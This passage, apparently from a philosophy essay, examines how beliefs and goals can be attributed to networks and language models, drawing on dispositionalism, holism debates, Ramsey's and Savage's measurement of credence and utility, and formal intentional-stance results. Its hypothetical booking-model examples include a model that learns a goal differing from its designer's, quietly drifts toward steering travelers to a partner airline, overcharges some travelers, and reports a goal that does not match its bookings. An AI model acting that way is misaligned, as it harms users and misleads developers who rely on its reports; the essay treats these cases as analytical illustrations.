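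Computational descriptions avoid the circle, but someone still has to decide which of a machine's many transitions count as planning, and it's hard to see how to do that except by comparing them with the common-sense stereotype. A detailed description may also fit only one kind of machine. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) do tie belief to the workings of the mind, holding that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations and that generalizations about how beliefs form, persist and change determine what those relations are.

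Schwitzgebel replies with an example. Trina *believes* that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan has all the same dispositions to act, think and feel, but has an unusual inner architecture, so we say that Jordan *schmelieves* it. We would want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and for most purposes it would be more useful than "believes" or "schmelieves". Schwitzgebel suspects that this is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along. The example is fairly convincing about everyday talk, but it doesn't show that psychologists have no use for a narrower concept.

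For networks, it seems best to combine the stereotype with computational description. A researcher can use the stereotype to decide what to look for, such as a state that sets up intermediate steps and drops them when they stop being useful. She can then use a computational description of a particular network to check whether it has such a state. This would not define "want" for every possible system, but her reasons for attributing a goal to the network would not rest on its outputs alone.

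### Coffee and sleep

Desires often conflict. *Desires and Dispositions* (Ashwell 2009) describes someone who wants coffee because she loves the taste, but also wants to avoid it so that she can sleep. If a desire is a disposition to act, we need to explain what happens to her desire for coffee when she doesn't drink it.

On the usual functionalist picture, mental states determine what someone is disposed to do only in combination. If a woman wants to drink a coffee but also wants to refrain, her desires together might produce a single disposition to leave the coffee alone. Ashwell's *Conflicts of Desire* argues that conflicting desires instead bring conflicting dispositions to behave, so the woman is disposed to drink the coffee and also disposed to refrain. The paper appeals to the ordinary experience of wants that pull us in different directions and sometimes overpower one another.

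A simple physical case suggests that an object can have conflicting dispositions without contradiction. A nail midway between two equal magnets is disposed to move toward each of them, but it stays where it is because each magnet masks the effect of the other. Ashwell argues for conflicting dispositions on grounds independent of the philosophy of mind before applying the idea to desire. She proposes that dispositions are the fundamental properties from which a mind is built, so they do more than summarize what the whole mind would do.

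Schwitzgebel would describe many such conflicts differently. He imagines being on a diet and facing a chocolate cake. He feels an urge to reach for it, but he also turns his eyes away and tells other people that he won't eat it. Schwitzgebel suggests we might say he has a mixture of dispositions instead of two conflicting desires. Some of these dispositions fit wanting to eat the cake and others don't, as someone might be extraverted in some ways and introverted in others. He would then be in between wanting the cake and not wanting it.

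The idea of an in-between state works well for belief. Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but feels afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. It seems wrong to insist that she really believes one thing or the other, and we feel that she would settle the matter if she thought it through. The woman who wants coffee has no such question to settle. She can see clearly that coffee tastes good and would keep her awake, and still want both the taste and the sleep. Ashwell complains that philosophers overlook conflicts of this kind because they assume that desire is much like belief, and the contrast with Geraldine supports her.

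We can also show that the woman has both wants by changing the options she is offered. Suppose the taste of coffee is worth 3 to her and a good night's sleep is worth 5. At night she will refuse coffee, since 5 is more than 3. In the morning, when sleep is not at stake, she will drink it. If someone offers her decaffeinated coffee at night, with a taste worth 2, she will take it, because 2 + 5 is more than 5. Neither want alone would explain all three choices.

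A functionalist can also use this answer, because a single set of values fits everything the woman does. Her choices therefore do not prove Ashwell's metaphysical claim that she has two opposed dispositions at the same moment. They do show that a desire someone doesn't act on can be as real as the one they do act on, and that we miss it if we only watch what they do in one situation. Cognitive dispositions can help us notice such a desire. On the evening when she refuses the coffee, the woman may wonder whether there is any decaf in the cupboard, and that thought is a sign that she still wants coffee.

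### Attention, plans and written reasoning

A cognitive disposition in a network would be a tendency to enter one inner state because of another, in a way that resembles noticing, inferring or planning. Language agents have some clear candidates. The agents in Smallville consider their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to a new observation, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this to the role that Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu give desire in directing attention. An agent whose goal is to hold a party might pay attention to the news that the café will close early, while an agent with no such goal ignores it. This differs from the component of a language model that engineers call "attention", which controls how much each part of a text affects the processing of another, whether or not the model has any goals.

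Updates to a plan are another candidate. Suppose an agent is assigned to book a flight, but a filter blocks every payment, so it never books anything. Its stored plan may still change from one airline to another, and then from flying to taking the train. A tester would find a good deal of evidence of a goal in these successive plans, but none in the list of completed purchases.

Many language models also write out steps of reasoning before they answer. If a policy gives a system's output for every input history, then this written reasoning is part of the output, and a disposition to produce it is a behavioral disposition. But writing can also be a way of thinking. Milligan notes that by "action" Strawson means overt public behavior, as opposed to the kind of action involved in mental arithmetic. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper is doing both. Others can see her write, and she is working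 out the answer as she writes, because each line depends on the one before.

A model's written reasoning may be cognition even though we can read it. The test is whether later steps depend on it. Suppose a researcher changes "the train is cheaper" to "the flight is cheaper" in the middle of the reasoning. If the model then books the flight, the sentence functioned as a belief in its planning. If the model books the train whatever the text says, the sentence was only another output, like a speech someone gives after making up his mind. The same model may depend on its written steps for a hard problem and ignore them for an easy one.

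Reading a model's plan is usually more informative than watching only its final action, but the reader still has to interpret the plan. A model that writes "I should find the cheapest ticket" may want to save the user money, or it may want to seem helpful and believe that helpful assistants write this way. Changing the sentence shows whether it affects what the model does next, but doesn't by itself show which of these goals the model has.

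### A system with no experiences

Most people who attribute goals to networks do not suppose that networks feel disappointed when they fail. If a network has no conscious experiences, it lacks every phenomenal disposition in the stereotype for wanting. Schwitzgebel holds that such an entity could at best be an in-between case of a believer, and his account of desire implies the same about wanting. On the stricter hedonic theory, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system that cannot feel pleasure has no desires.

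Schwitzgebel defends the phenomenal part of the stereotype by asking why we care what people believe. We want to know what a friend will say about our clothes and also what she will privately feel about them. He also imagines someone who always avoids plaid dungarees and calls them hideous, but who feels a secret delight whenever she sees a pair, or experiences only the sound of a trumpet. Most of us would hesitate to say that she believes they are hideous. Schwitzgebel expects people's intuitions to differ about someone who behaves the same way but has no experience at all.

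Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that wanting requires experience. They think we can conceive of someone whose moral desires move her to act from duty without any pleasure. If advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly learn that they had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. They also say they know of no argument by Schwitzgebel that phenomenal dispositions explain belief better than cognitive ones, which already let a dispositionalist answer the usual objections to behaviorism. His appeal to what we care about is a kind of argument, but it supports keeping experience in the concept we apply to our friends more than in one we use to predict machines.

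Schwitzgebel suggests a separate concept for machines, "belief" with an asterisk. A system believes* something if it has the right behavioral dispositions, along with cognitive dispositions that can be described through networks of behavioral ones. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer, rarely produces text that denies the fact or implies ignorance of it, uses the fact when it bears on another question, and keeps doing all this unless it meets contrary evidence. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and it gave iron at the start of its answer and cobalt at the end. He concluded that the language models of the time had no stable belief* on matters like this, though he thought this was changing fast.

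We can easily define a matching concept of wanting*. A nursing robot wants* to give a patient her pills if it goes to the drawer where it believes* they are, looks elsewhere when the drawer is empty, asks whether somebody has moved them, changes its route when a corridor is closed, and continues to act in such ways across many situations. This is roughly what "goal" means in the sense that requires no consciousness.

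But without experience, the account also loses one of the two things that determined the cognitive states. On Schwitzgebel's later view, a person's cognitive states are placeholders between behavior and experience, so a feeling of surprise at finding a battery could help settle what the person believed. In a system that feels nothing, those states depend on behavior alone. Schwitzgebel accepts that his view of belief*, unlike his view of belief, is a form of behaviorism. A critic can therefore reverse the robot's beliefs* and wants* together, as she did with the two-door agent, unless the robot's behavior across many situations or its inner workings rule out the reversal.

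## Whether two systems can share a goal

If an agent's beliefs partly define its desires, then learning something might change what it wants as well as what it believes. Two people would rarely want the same thing, because almost no two people agree about everything. And if a network has learned anything since last week, nobody could say that it still has the same goal.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore pressed this worry in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). They thought a tempting argument had led many philosophers to accept holism, and they wanted to show its unwelcome consequences.

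### From one difference to all of them

In the encyclopedia article *Holism*, Block (1998) explains how functionalists can end up as holists. A theory of the whole mind has to mention every difference in stimuli or responses that could matter mentally. The difference between saying "damn" and "darn" can matter, since someone may have a policy of saying only one of them. Suppose your pains lead to "darn" and mine lead to "damn". Then our pains play different roles, as do our desires to avoid pain, the beliefs that interact with those desires, and so on. If each state is defined by its exact role in the theory, you and I have no mental states in common.

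For desires, the argument runs as follows.

1. A desire is the desire it is partly because of its relations to the agent's other mental states.
2. No principle separates the relations that matter from those that don't, so they all matter.
3. So if two agents differ in any of these relations, they share no desires.
4. Any two agents differ in some of these relations, and so does one agent before and after learning something.
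5. So no two agents share a desire, and no desire survives learning.

Ludwig (1993) states the result for one person over time in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?* Let Q(t) be all of a person's attitudes (beliefs, desires, fears and so on) at time t. On the extreme view, any one of these attitudes lasts from t to t′ only if Q(t) = Q(t′). So a woman who wants a cup of tea and then notices that it is raining loses that desire, although she may gain a new one that she would report in the same words.

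This would make it impossible to change one's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) explains that someone who stops believing that dogs make good pets would no longer mean the same thing by "dog" or "pet", so there would be no single claim that she used to accept and now rejects. The view would also undermine psychological generalizations, such as that thirsty people who believe there is water in front of them generally try to drink it, because hardly any two people would share that belief. *Two-Factor Theories, Meaning Holism, and Intentionalistic Psychology* reports Fodor's complaint that such a psychology would consist of generalizations that fail to generalize.

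Block thinks a holist can keep some psychological laws. One such law is that, for any action and any goal, someone who wants the goal and believes the action is required for it will try to perform the action. This law could be true of everyone even if no two people ever had the same goal. But it doesn't help a tester who says that a network *still* wants to reach the exit, because her claim requires one particular goal to have lasted from one test to the next.

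### Do all the relations matter?

LePore (1996), in *Reflexions sobre l'holisme*, sets out the argument from the book and finds it weaker than it first looked. He calls a property anatomic if a thing can have it only when at least one other thing does too. Being a sibling is anatomic, while being a rock is not. A property is holistic if a thing can have it only when many others do, as with being a member of a crowd. The argument's first premise is that being one of Smith's beliefs is anatomic. The second is that no principle separates the beliefs he needs in order to have a given belief from the ones he doesn't need. The conclusion is that being one of his beliefs is holistic.

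The starting claim could mean that Smith can't have a given belief without having some other belief, no matter which, or that there is a *particular* belief he must also have. LePore thinks the argument needs the second reading. But if Smith needs one particular further belief, and nothing separates the beliefs he needs from the rest, then to believe anything he must believe every proposition there is. On this reading the argument is valid, but its conclusion is absurd, so at least one premise must be false.

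The same ambiguity affects the first premise about desire. Schlosser's claim that desire is essentially linked to belief is plausible if it means that a creature with no beliefs could not want anything. It doesn't follow that wanting tea requires any particular belief about the weather. Ludwig likewise doesn't count it as holism when what people do out of a desire depends on their other attitudes. The same kind of dependence exists in any system to which we can add further causes. So someone can accept the circularity objection's premises about behavior without accepting that desires change whenever beliefs do.

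Ludwig also argues that the extreme view contradicts itself. We count two beliefs as different only if it is possible to have one without the other. For example, someone could believe that there are animals without believing that there are giraffes. An extreme holist says that a person has many beliefs but could not have any of them without all the others. By that standard, they would be a single belief. Ludwig doubts that anyone has seriously held the view in this form.

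Holists also need more than the claim that all of an agent's states help to determine what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that a change in what determines a meaning need not change the meaning. Similarly, every vote helps to determine who wins an election, but one voter's change of mind usually leaves the winner the same. A holist about desire has to show that changing an agent's other states would change what she wants, as changing a vote changes the exact count.

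### An assistant learns about a fee

Suppose a language model books trips, and its developers say its goal is to find the cheapest trip. On one route the flight costs 60 euros and the train 80, so the model books the flight. The airline then starts charging 40 euros for a suitcase. The developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of documents about the new charge. For a traveler with a suitcase, the flight now costs 100 euros, so the model books the train.

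On the extreme view, the model lost its goal when it learned about the fee, even though the goal seems to play the same role as before. Together with a belief about which trip is cheapest, it leads the model to book that trip. A Ramsey definition of the goal would describe this pattern for *any* such belief, including beliefs the model doesn't have yet, so it still applies now that the model has a different belief about which trip is cheapest.

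Fine-tuning could also have changed the goal. Suppose the model learned nothing about the fee but came to prefer trains enough to pay up to 30 euros extra for one. It would still believe the flight costs 60 euros, but it would book the train because the train costs only 20 euros more. If the traveler had only hand luggage and so didn't owe the fee, this model would still book the train, while a model that had only learned about the fee would book the flight.

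| | With a suitcase | Hand luggage only |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | flight | flight |
| Learned about the fee, same goal | train | flight |
| Did not learn about the fee, now prefers trains | train | train |

A developer who asks whether the goal survived wants to know which of the last two rows is true. The extreme holist says the goal has changed in both, which wouldn't help her even if it were correct. Real fine-tuning rarely changes just one belief. It adjusts many weights at once, and the model may now end its messages with "Done" instead of "Booked", a difference like the one between "damn" and "darn". We need a way to say that this difference doesn't matter.

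### Ignoring some of the differences

Molecularists hold that only a few of a state's relations make it what it is. A molecularist could say that wanting the cheapest trip requires a tendency to book whatever one believes is cheapest, and does not depend on how one ends a message. To extend this account to other states, she needs a principle for choosing which relations count. Block reports that after years of discussion, nobody had proposed a functional feature that all pains and only pains have. Some molecularists, including William Lycan and Georges Rey, expect psychology to supply one.

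But molecularists may not need a sharp line. Block points out that we can't say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. The choice of relations may also depend on what we want to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Akeel Bilgrami thinks that only some of our beliefs about sugar matter when someone offers us sugar in coffee. We can agree about its taste and color while disagreeing about where it comes from. Similarly, the developers could decide that prices matter to their question and wording doesn't. They should decide this before they look at the results, though. Otherwise, whether they call a change learning or a new goal could depend on whether they like it.

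Another reply is that two states don't need exactly the same content. Gilbert Harman and Block have suggested that states can be more or less similar in content, and that similarity is enough for communication and for changing one's mind. Pessin (*In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, 1995) similarly concedes that holism faces Fodor and LePore's problems in principle, but thinks it can avoid them in practice.

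This reply needs a measure of similarity, and Fodor and LePore object that a holist can't base one on shared beliefs. Suppose we say that a husband and wife mean nearly the same thing by "cat" because they share most of their beliefs about cats. Those beliefs also involve words such as "pet" and "mammal". According to holism, the couple mean different things by those words too, so a holist can't say that they share the beliefs.

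For networks, the developers can measure the difference without mentioning content, by giving both versions of the model the same 10,000 requests and counting how often the bookings differ. But this count can give the wrong answer. Learning about the fee might change 2,000 bookings without changing the goal. A new habit of overcharging travelers who mention an expense account might change only 50, even though those 50 reveal a new goal. To give the 50 more weight, the developers must already have some idea of which differences come from the goal and which from the model's beliefs.

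Similarity also fades over a series of changes. Suppose each round of fine-tuning leads the model to send another 5 percent of travelers to a partner airline regardless of price. Each version is very similar to the one before it, but after ten rounds the model ignores price for half of travelers. So the developers need to compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one.

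### Fitting most of the description

Lewis allows a state to play its role imperfectly, which also offers a reply to holism. Block illustrates this reply with the word "if". Suppose three inferences, A, B and C, are closely tied to its meaning. We can define "if" as whatever satisfies A and B, or A and C, or B and C. Two people who disagree about one of the inferences may then still mean the same thing by "if".

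We could describe the goal of finding the cheapest trip in the same way:

- **A:** The model books whichever trip it believes is cheapest.
- **B:** It looks for a price when it doesn't have one.
- **C:** It changes a booking when it comes to believe that another trip is cheaper.

Suppose fine-tuning for speed stops the model from reopening bookings. The model still satisfies A and B, so it keeps the goal. This test also detects the slow drift toward the partner airline, because the developers compare every version with the same description instead of with the previous version. They don't need to assume the two versions have the same beliefs, as long as both fit the description well enough.

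But a looser definition, as Block notes, is more likely to fit several things. A model whose goal was to maximize commission on searches and rebookings might satisfy B and C without ever booking the cheapest trip first. We could exclude it by giving A more weight, but then we have to say why A matters more, which is the molecularist's problem again. The problem is milder here because small mistakes in the weights will affect only borderline cases.

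One state could also fit half of a description while another state fits the other half. Owens discusses Stephen Stich's suggestion that a mind might keep "two sets of books", one for what the person says and one for what she does. In an experiment that Stich cites, people with insomnia took a placebo. Those who heard that it would relieve their symptoms took longer than usual to fall asleep, apparently because they inferred that their thoughts must be especially troubling. When the experimenters asked what had kept them awake, they mentioned troubling thoughts but denied that the pill had played a part. A booking model could be similarly divided. If fine-tuning changed the state behind its statements about its goal but not the one behind its bookings, developers who asked it what it wants would get the false impression that its goal had changed.

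### Fixing content by causes

Fodor's own reply uses the kind of causal account he applied to zebras and painted mules. On that account, a thought's connections with other thoughts don't affect what it is about, so there could even be a mind with only one belief. If he is right, a model can learn about baggage fees without changing what its thoughts about trains are about.

Somebody has to explain which causes count, as with Stalnaker's optimal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds no agreement on how to allow for mistakes, and notes that causal theories suit words like "cat" much better than words like "quickly" or "unless". Goals raise a further difficulty, because a trip nobody has taken yet can't cause anything. The content of a desire for that trip would have to be built from parts that do have suitable causes, such as thoughts of trains and prices.

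Causes also don't explain what makes a state a *desire*. The belief that one will win the lottery and the desire to win it have the same content, but as Block observes, only the belief leads to test-driving a Ferrari. So we still need roles to tell wanting from believing. Two-factor theories use both causes and roles. They use reference to things in the world to explain how people can agree and disagree, and a holistic inner role to explain how people think and act. Fodor and LePore ask what keeps the two factors together, since nothing in the theory seems to stop a thought from having the inner role of "water" while referring to the number four.

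An example Block takes from Hilary Putnam shows why the difference between the two factors matters for goals. Two children who are exactly alike inside grow up in different communities, one of which uses "grug" for beer and the other for whisky. Neither child knows what grug is at ten, but both have found out by twelve. Block argues that the inner factor of their "grug" thoughts has changed, because it was the same in both children at ten and differs now. But suppose the child in the beer-drinking community has wanted to try grug all along. In a clear sense, she wanted to try beer at ten and still does, even though she has learned a good deal about it. Goals can survive ordinary learning if we identify them by what they are about, but often can't if we identify them by their exact inner role.

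### The designer's goal and the model's

The best account for networks seems to combine causes and roles, as Stalnaker's account of belief does, and to tolerate imperfect fit, as Lewis's does. The designer of the booking model knows thousands of things that the model doesn't, such as what it is like to miss a train, but they can still share the goal of getting travelers the cheapest trip.

A more serious doubt is whether the model's goal is about the same thing as hers. Suppose that, before the baggage fee, her team trained the model by rewarding it for booking the trip with the lowest advertised fare, which was then also the trip with the lowest total cost. The training may have produced a model whose goal is a low advertised fare, while the designer's goal is a low total cost. Even with full information about the fee, such a model might still book the 60-euro flight for someone with a suitcase.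 In that case the model never had the designer's goal, even though the two would have made all the same choices before the fee.

### From one mental state to the rest

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use connections between mental states to argue *for* attributing minds to language models. Philosophers discussing these models usually argue about one mental capacity at a time. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that Cappelen and Dever's book *Going Whole Hog* (2025) is an exception, since it defends attributing a broad range of capacities to the models but takes no position on whether they are conscious.

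They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They add that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things has beliefs. On their account, answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and anything with intentions has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

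Cappelen and Dever claim that one mental state is good evidence of another, not that the links between states define them, so the links don't invite the holism objection. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have strong evidence that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Similarly, they argue that it isn't enough for a critic to imagine a system that answers questions without having a mind. She has to identify something that language models lack and show that minds need it. Because evidence allows for exceptions, a model can fit the network imperfectly and still have beliefs and goals.

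They also consider someone who agrees that the chatbot Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They reply that we constantly infer what people know from their answers, as teachers do when they set tests, and that he needs a reason to treat Claude differently. One possible reason is that we learned the links between answers and knowledge from people, and a language model learns from text that people wrote. It might reproduce the way people answer questions without having the states that usually lie behind their answers. This doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the links less reliable for language models than for people. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional theories of the mind build in assumptions about human beings. That is a reason not to demand that a network's mind be just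 like ours, and also to check whether links we know from people hold for networks.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that a model has some goal whenever it answers, and that goal may be just to answer the question. Showing that a goal lasts from one conversation to the next, or through fine-tuning, requires further evidence, such as what the booking model does for a traveler with only hand luggage.

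## How far choices fix beliefs and goals together

If an agent always takes the left door, we can infer only that the two brackets in the two-door formula have the same sign. But we may be able to infer much more from many choices together. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, whose technique for defining theoretical terms Lewis later adopted, described a way to measure a person's credences and utilities together, using only her preferences. If his method works, a tester can find out what an agent wants without first knowing what it believes.

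### Ramsey's coin

Ramsey set out the method in his essay "Truth and Probability". He assumed that people do what they think is most likely to get them what they want. He regarded this as a useful approximation. In today's terms, his subject maximizes expected utility. To separate her credences from her utilities, he started with one credence that he could identify before knowing how much she valued anything.

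Suppose a woman can win a bicycle, a tent, a lamp or nothing, and prefers them in that order. The tester has a coin, and the woman does not care for its own sake which way it lands. Ramsey called a proposition of this kind ethically neutral. The tester offers her two bets:

> a bicycle if the coin lands heads, nothing if it lands tails
>
> nothing if the coin lands heads, a bicycle if it lands tails

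Let *h* be her credence in heads, and *B* and *N* the utilities of the bicycle and of nothing. The expected gain from taking the first bet instead of the second is (2*h* − 1)(*B* − *N*), the same formula as in the two-door case. If she is indifferent between the bets, this product is zero. She prefers a bicycle to nothing, so *B* − *N* is not zero, and *h* must be ½. If she had preferred one of the bets, we would know only whether *h* was above or below ½.

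The tester can now use the coin to measure utilities. She sets nothing at 0 and the bicycle at 100, an arbitrary choice like setting freezing at 0 degrees and boiling at 100. If the woman is indifferent between a tent for certain and a bicycle on heads with nothing on tails, the tent is worth 50. If she is indifferent between a lamp for certain and a tent on heads with nothing on tails, the lamp is worth 25. Ramsey's general test compares differences in value. If she is indifferent between "α if heads, δ if tails" and "β if heads, γ if tails", then ½α + ½δ = ½β + ½γ, so the step from β to α is as large as the step from δ to γ. With enough prizes and consistent preferences, the tester can construct a whole utility scale.

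An observer who has the woman's utilities can measure her credences in other propositions. Suppose the woman is indifferent between a lamp for certain and a bet that pays a bicycle if her train is late and nothing if it is on time. The lamp is worth 25, the bicycle 100 and nothing 0, so her credence that the train will be late is 25/100, or 0.25. In general, if she is indifferent between an outcome with utility α for certain and a bet that pays an outcome with utility β if a proposition is true and one with utility γ if it is false, her credence in the proposition is (α − γ)/(β − γ). Changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale leaves this ratio the same.

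This is an impressive answer to anyone who thinks that we can never separate belief from desire. But Ramsey remarked that to discover how someone ranks all possible courses of the world, we would need the power of the Almighty and would have to persuade the subject that we had it. The second requirement concerns the subject's beliefs. The woman's choices show how much she values a bicycle only if she understands "bicycle" in the ordinary way and trusts the tester to honor the bet. The critic who insisted that an agent mistakes apples for batteries can similarly claim that the agent is mistaken about the bets. Ramsey's method therefore measures most of a person's credences by assuming a few others, about what the tester is offering her. This assumption is small when the subject is a cooperative adult, but it may not be when the subject is an unfamiliar network.

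### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage did without the neutral coin. He described a decision with three things: states, which are the ways the world might be; consequences, which are what might happen to the agent; and acts, which assign a consequence to every state. Carrying an umbrella, for example, is an act that leads to staying dry if it rains and to carrying a useless umbrella if it doesn't. Savage supposed that an agent has preferences among all such acts, including artificial ones, and that they meet these conditions:

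- She can compare any two acts, and if she prefers the first to the second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.
- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, her preference between the acts doesn't depend on what those consequences are. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- She ranks consequences in the same order whatever the state.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
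- She isn't indifferent between everything.
- She can divide the states so finely that changing what happens in any one small part never reverses a strict preference.

With one more technical condition, for acts with infinitely many consequences, Savage proved that there are a probability function *P* and a utility function *u* such that she prefers act *f* to act *g* exactly when *f* has the higher expected utility:

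> Σ *P*(*s*)*u*(*f*(*s*)) > Σ *P*(*s*)*u*(*g*(*s*))

The sums are over the states, and become integrals when there are infinitely many states. *P* is unique, and *u* is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The probabilities come from the conditions about bets and small parts. If she would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, she thinks rain is more likely. To measure her credence in rain, we could divide the states into 1,000 events that she is equally happy to bet on. If she values a bet on rain as much as a bet on 200 of these events together, her credence in rain is 0.2.

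The theorem applies to agents that meet its conditions, and real agents often don't. Many people violate the sure-thing principle in choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and some see no reason to change their minds. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that most current AI systems also fail conditions like Savage's. They add that Savage's theorem needs a complete ranking of acts, whereas a policy gives only the act the system most prefers. If a network goes left when it sees an apple there, we learn which door it prefers, but not whether it would rather have an apple in rain and a battery in sunshine or the reverse. To find out, a tester would have to construct those options and offer them.

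### Money in a dry year

Another limitation of Savage's utilities is that they depend only on consequences, so ten pounds has the same utility in every state. Suppose a farmer has a credence of 0.2 that it will rain this summer, and each pound has a utility of 1 to him whatever the weather. He prefers a bet that pays £10 if the summer is dry, with an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, to one that pays £30 if it rains, with an expected utility of 0.2 × 30 = 6.

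A second farmer thinks rain and dry weather equally likely. But drought would ruin his crop, so each pound is worth 1.6 to him in a dry summer and 0.4 in a wet one. For him the £10 bet is worth 0.5 × 16 = 8, and the £30 bet is worth 0.5 × 12 = 6. The two farmers will agree about these and all other bets we could offer them on the weather.

The same thing can be done with any agent. Let *u*(*s*, *x*) be the utility of consequence *x* in state *s*. Choose any other probability function *P*′ that gives some probability to the same states as *P*, and define a new utility function:

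> *u*′(*s*, *x*) = *u*(*s*, *x*)*P*(*s*)/*P*′(*s*)

When we multiply *u*′ by *P*′, the two *P*′s cancel, leaving *P*(*s*)*u*(*s*, *x*). Every act keeps its expected utility, so every preference stays the same.

The second farmer satisfies Savage's conditions. He prefers more money to less in either kind of summer, and the size of the prize doesn't affect which event he would rather bet on. Savage's method would therefore assign him a credence of 0.2 in rain, when his real credence is 0.5. The theorem guarantees a single *P* only if we also require the utility function to be the same in every state, and nothing in the farmer's choices supports that requirement. Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage in 1971, using the example of a man who would care little about money if his wife died in an operation. Savage replied that he thought such difficulties serious but could live with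 them until somebody found a better theory.

Ramsey's version does better here, because his prizes are whole courses of the world. A wet summer with an extra £10 and a dry summer with an extra £10 are separate prizes, and the tester can compare them by tossing the coin:

> heads: a wet summer with £10; tails: a dry summer without it
>
> heads: a wet summer without it; tails: a dry summer with £10

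The first farmer is indifferent between the bets, while the second farmer prefers the second bet. But to offer these bets seriously, the tester would have to control the weather, and the farmers would have to believe that she could. She can control the weather in a simulated game, so this test is much easier to run on networks than on farmers, as long as the network recognizes the scenes she builds.

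The same ambiguity can arise in training. Engineers could train a network with ordinary rewards on summers that are wet 20 percent of the time. Or they could make half the summers wet and multiply the rewards by 0.4 in wet summers and by 1.6 in dry ones. On average, both methods give the network the same incentives, so nobody could tell from the resulting policy whether the network "expects" little rain or "cares" little about what happens when it rains.

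### A goal for every policy

Ramsey and Savage started from preferences, whereas McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, start from a complete policy. They ask which beliefs and goals an observer could consistently attribute to a system if she knew everything it would do.

In this framework, a system receives one of finitely many inputs and gives one of finitely many outputs at each step. The observer imagines an environment that responds to the outputs with new inputs and need not resemble the system's real surroundings. At any step, this environment may also produce a success, which the system cannot see. If no other policy would have a better chance than the system's own of at least one success there, the observer may say that the system believes it is in that environment and has the goal of succeeding. A single imagined environment therefore supplies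 both the belief and the goal.

McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such reading. The easiest to find places the system in an environment where success is impossible. All policies do equally well there, so all are optimal, and we can describe any system as believing that nothing it does will succeed.

An observer might reasonably also require that the system's policy be the *only* optimal one, so that the explanation implies the system would do what it does and nothing else. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that every deterministic policy passes this test too. In its construction, a network that always goes left has a ¾ chance of success at every step, provided that it has always gone left so far. If it ever goes right, it enters a "doom" environment, where success is impossible.

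The network that always goes left is certain to succeed eventually. The chance that it has not yet succeeded is ¼ after one step, 1/16 after two and 1/64 after three, and keeps shrinking toward zero. If a network instead has some chance *q* of going right at the first step, then with a probability of at least *q*/4 it goes right before it has succeeded, and so never succeeds. The same reasoning applies to networks that first depart from the policy later. It also applies to a more complicated policy if we replace "always goes left" with "always does what the policy does".

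Policies that act at random cannot be uniquely optimal in this sense, because a random policy's chance of success is an average of the chances of several deterministic policies, and one of those must do at least as well as the average. They can be uniquely optimal if we compare a system only with others that share its limits. McGregor and colleagues describe a driver who has to pass the first motorway exit and take the second, but has no memory, so he can't tell whether he has already passed one. If he takes each exit he reaches with probability *e*, he succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)*e*, which is highest when *e* is ½. The uniquely best policy for drivers without memory is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit.

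The reading on which the network thinks it must go left or lose all hope explains very little, because it takes the policy and adds only that everything depends on following it. McGregor and colleagues accept this. Their framework determines which readings are consistent but does not rank them, and they doubt that attributing such a belief to a real agent would often be useful. They suspect that considering limits on memory and computation might provide a ranking. Even without a ranking, the theorem implies that nobody can show that a system has goals just by showing that its behavior is the best way of achieving *something*.

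McGregor and colleagues prove that requiring beliefs to change sensibly as evidence comes in excludes none of the silly readings, at least for systems without limits on what they can compute. If a policy is optimal for some imagined environment, then after any sequence of inputs and outputs, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, with the additional assumption that no success has happened yet. Someone who may already have won a prize without knowing it should make the same assumption when planning, because if she has won, what she does no longer matters.

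Looking at a system's internal states further limits which beliefs and goals we can attribute to it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assign a belief to each internal state of a machine. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's belief must follow by Bayes' rule from the old belief and the input, and the machine's outputs must be optimal given its beliefs. If nothing inside a box changes when the apple moves, we can't say that the box's belief about where the apple is has changed. The beliefs can still be false, because the test requires only that they be consistent with one another and with the outputs. McGregor and colleagues note that interpretations of this kind are not unique either.

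### Does the simplest reading win?

Scientists usually prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this method will not work for choosing between belief-goal pairs that fit an agent's behavior. They were writing about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their mathematics applies to any agent whose policy we know.

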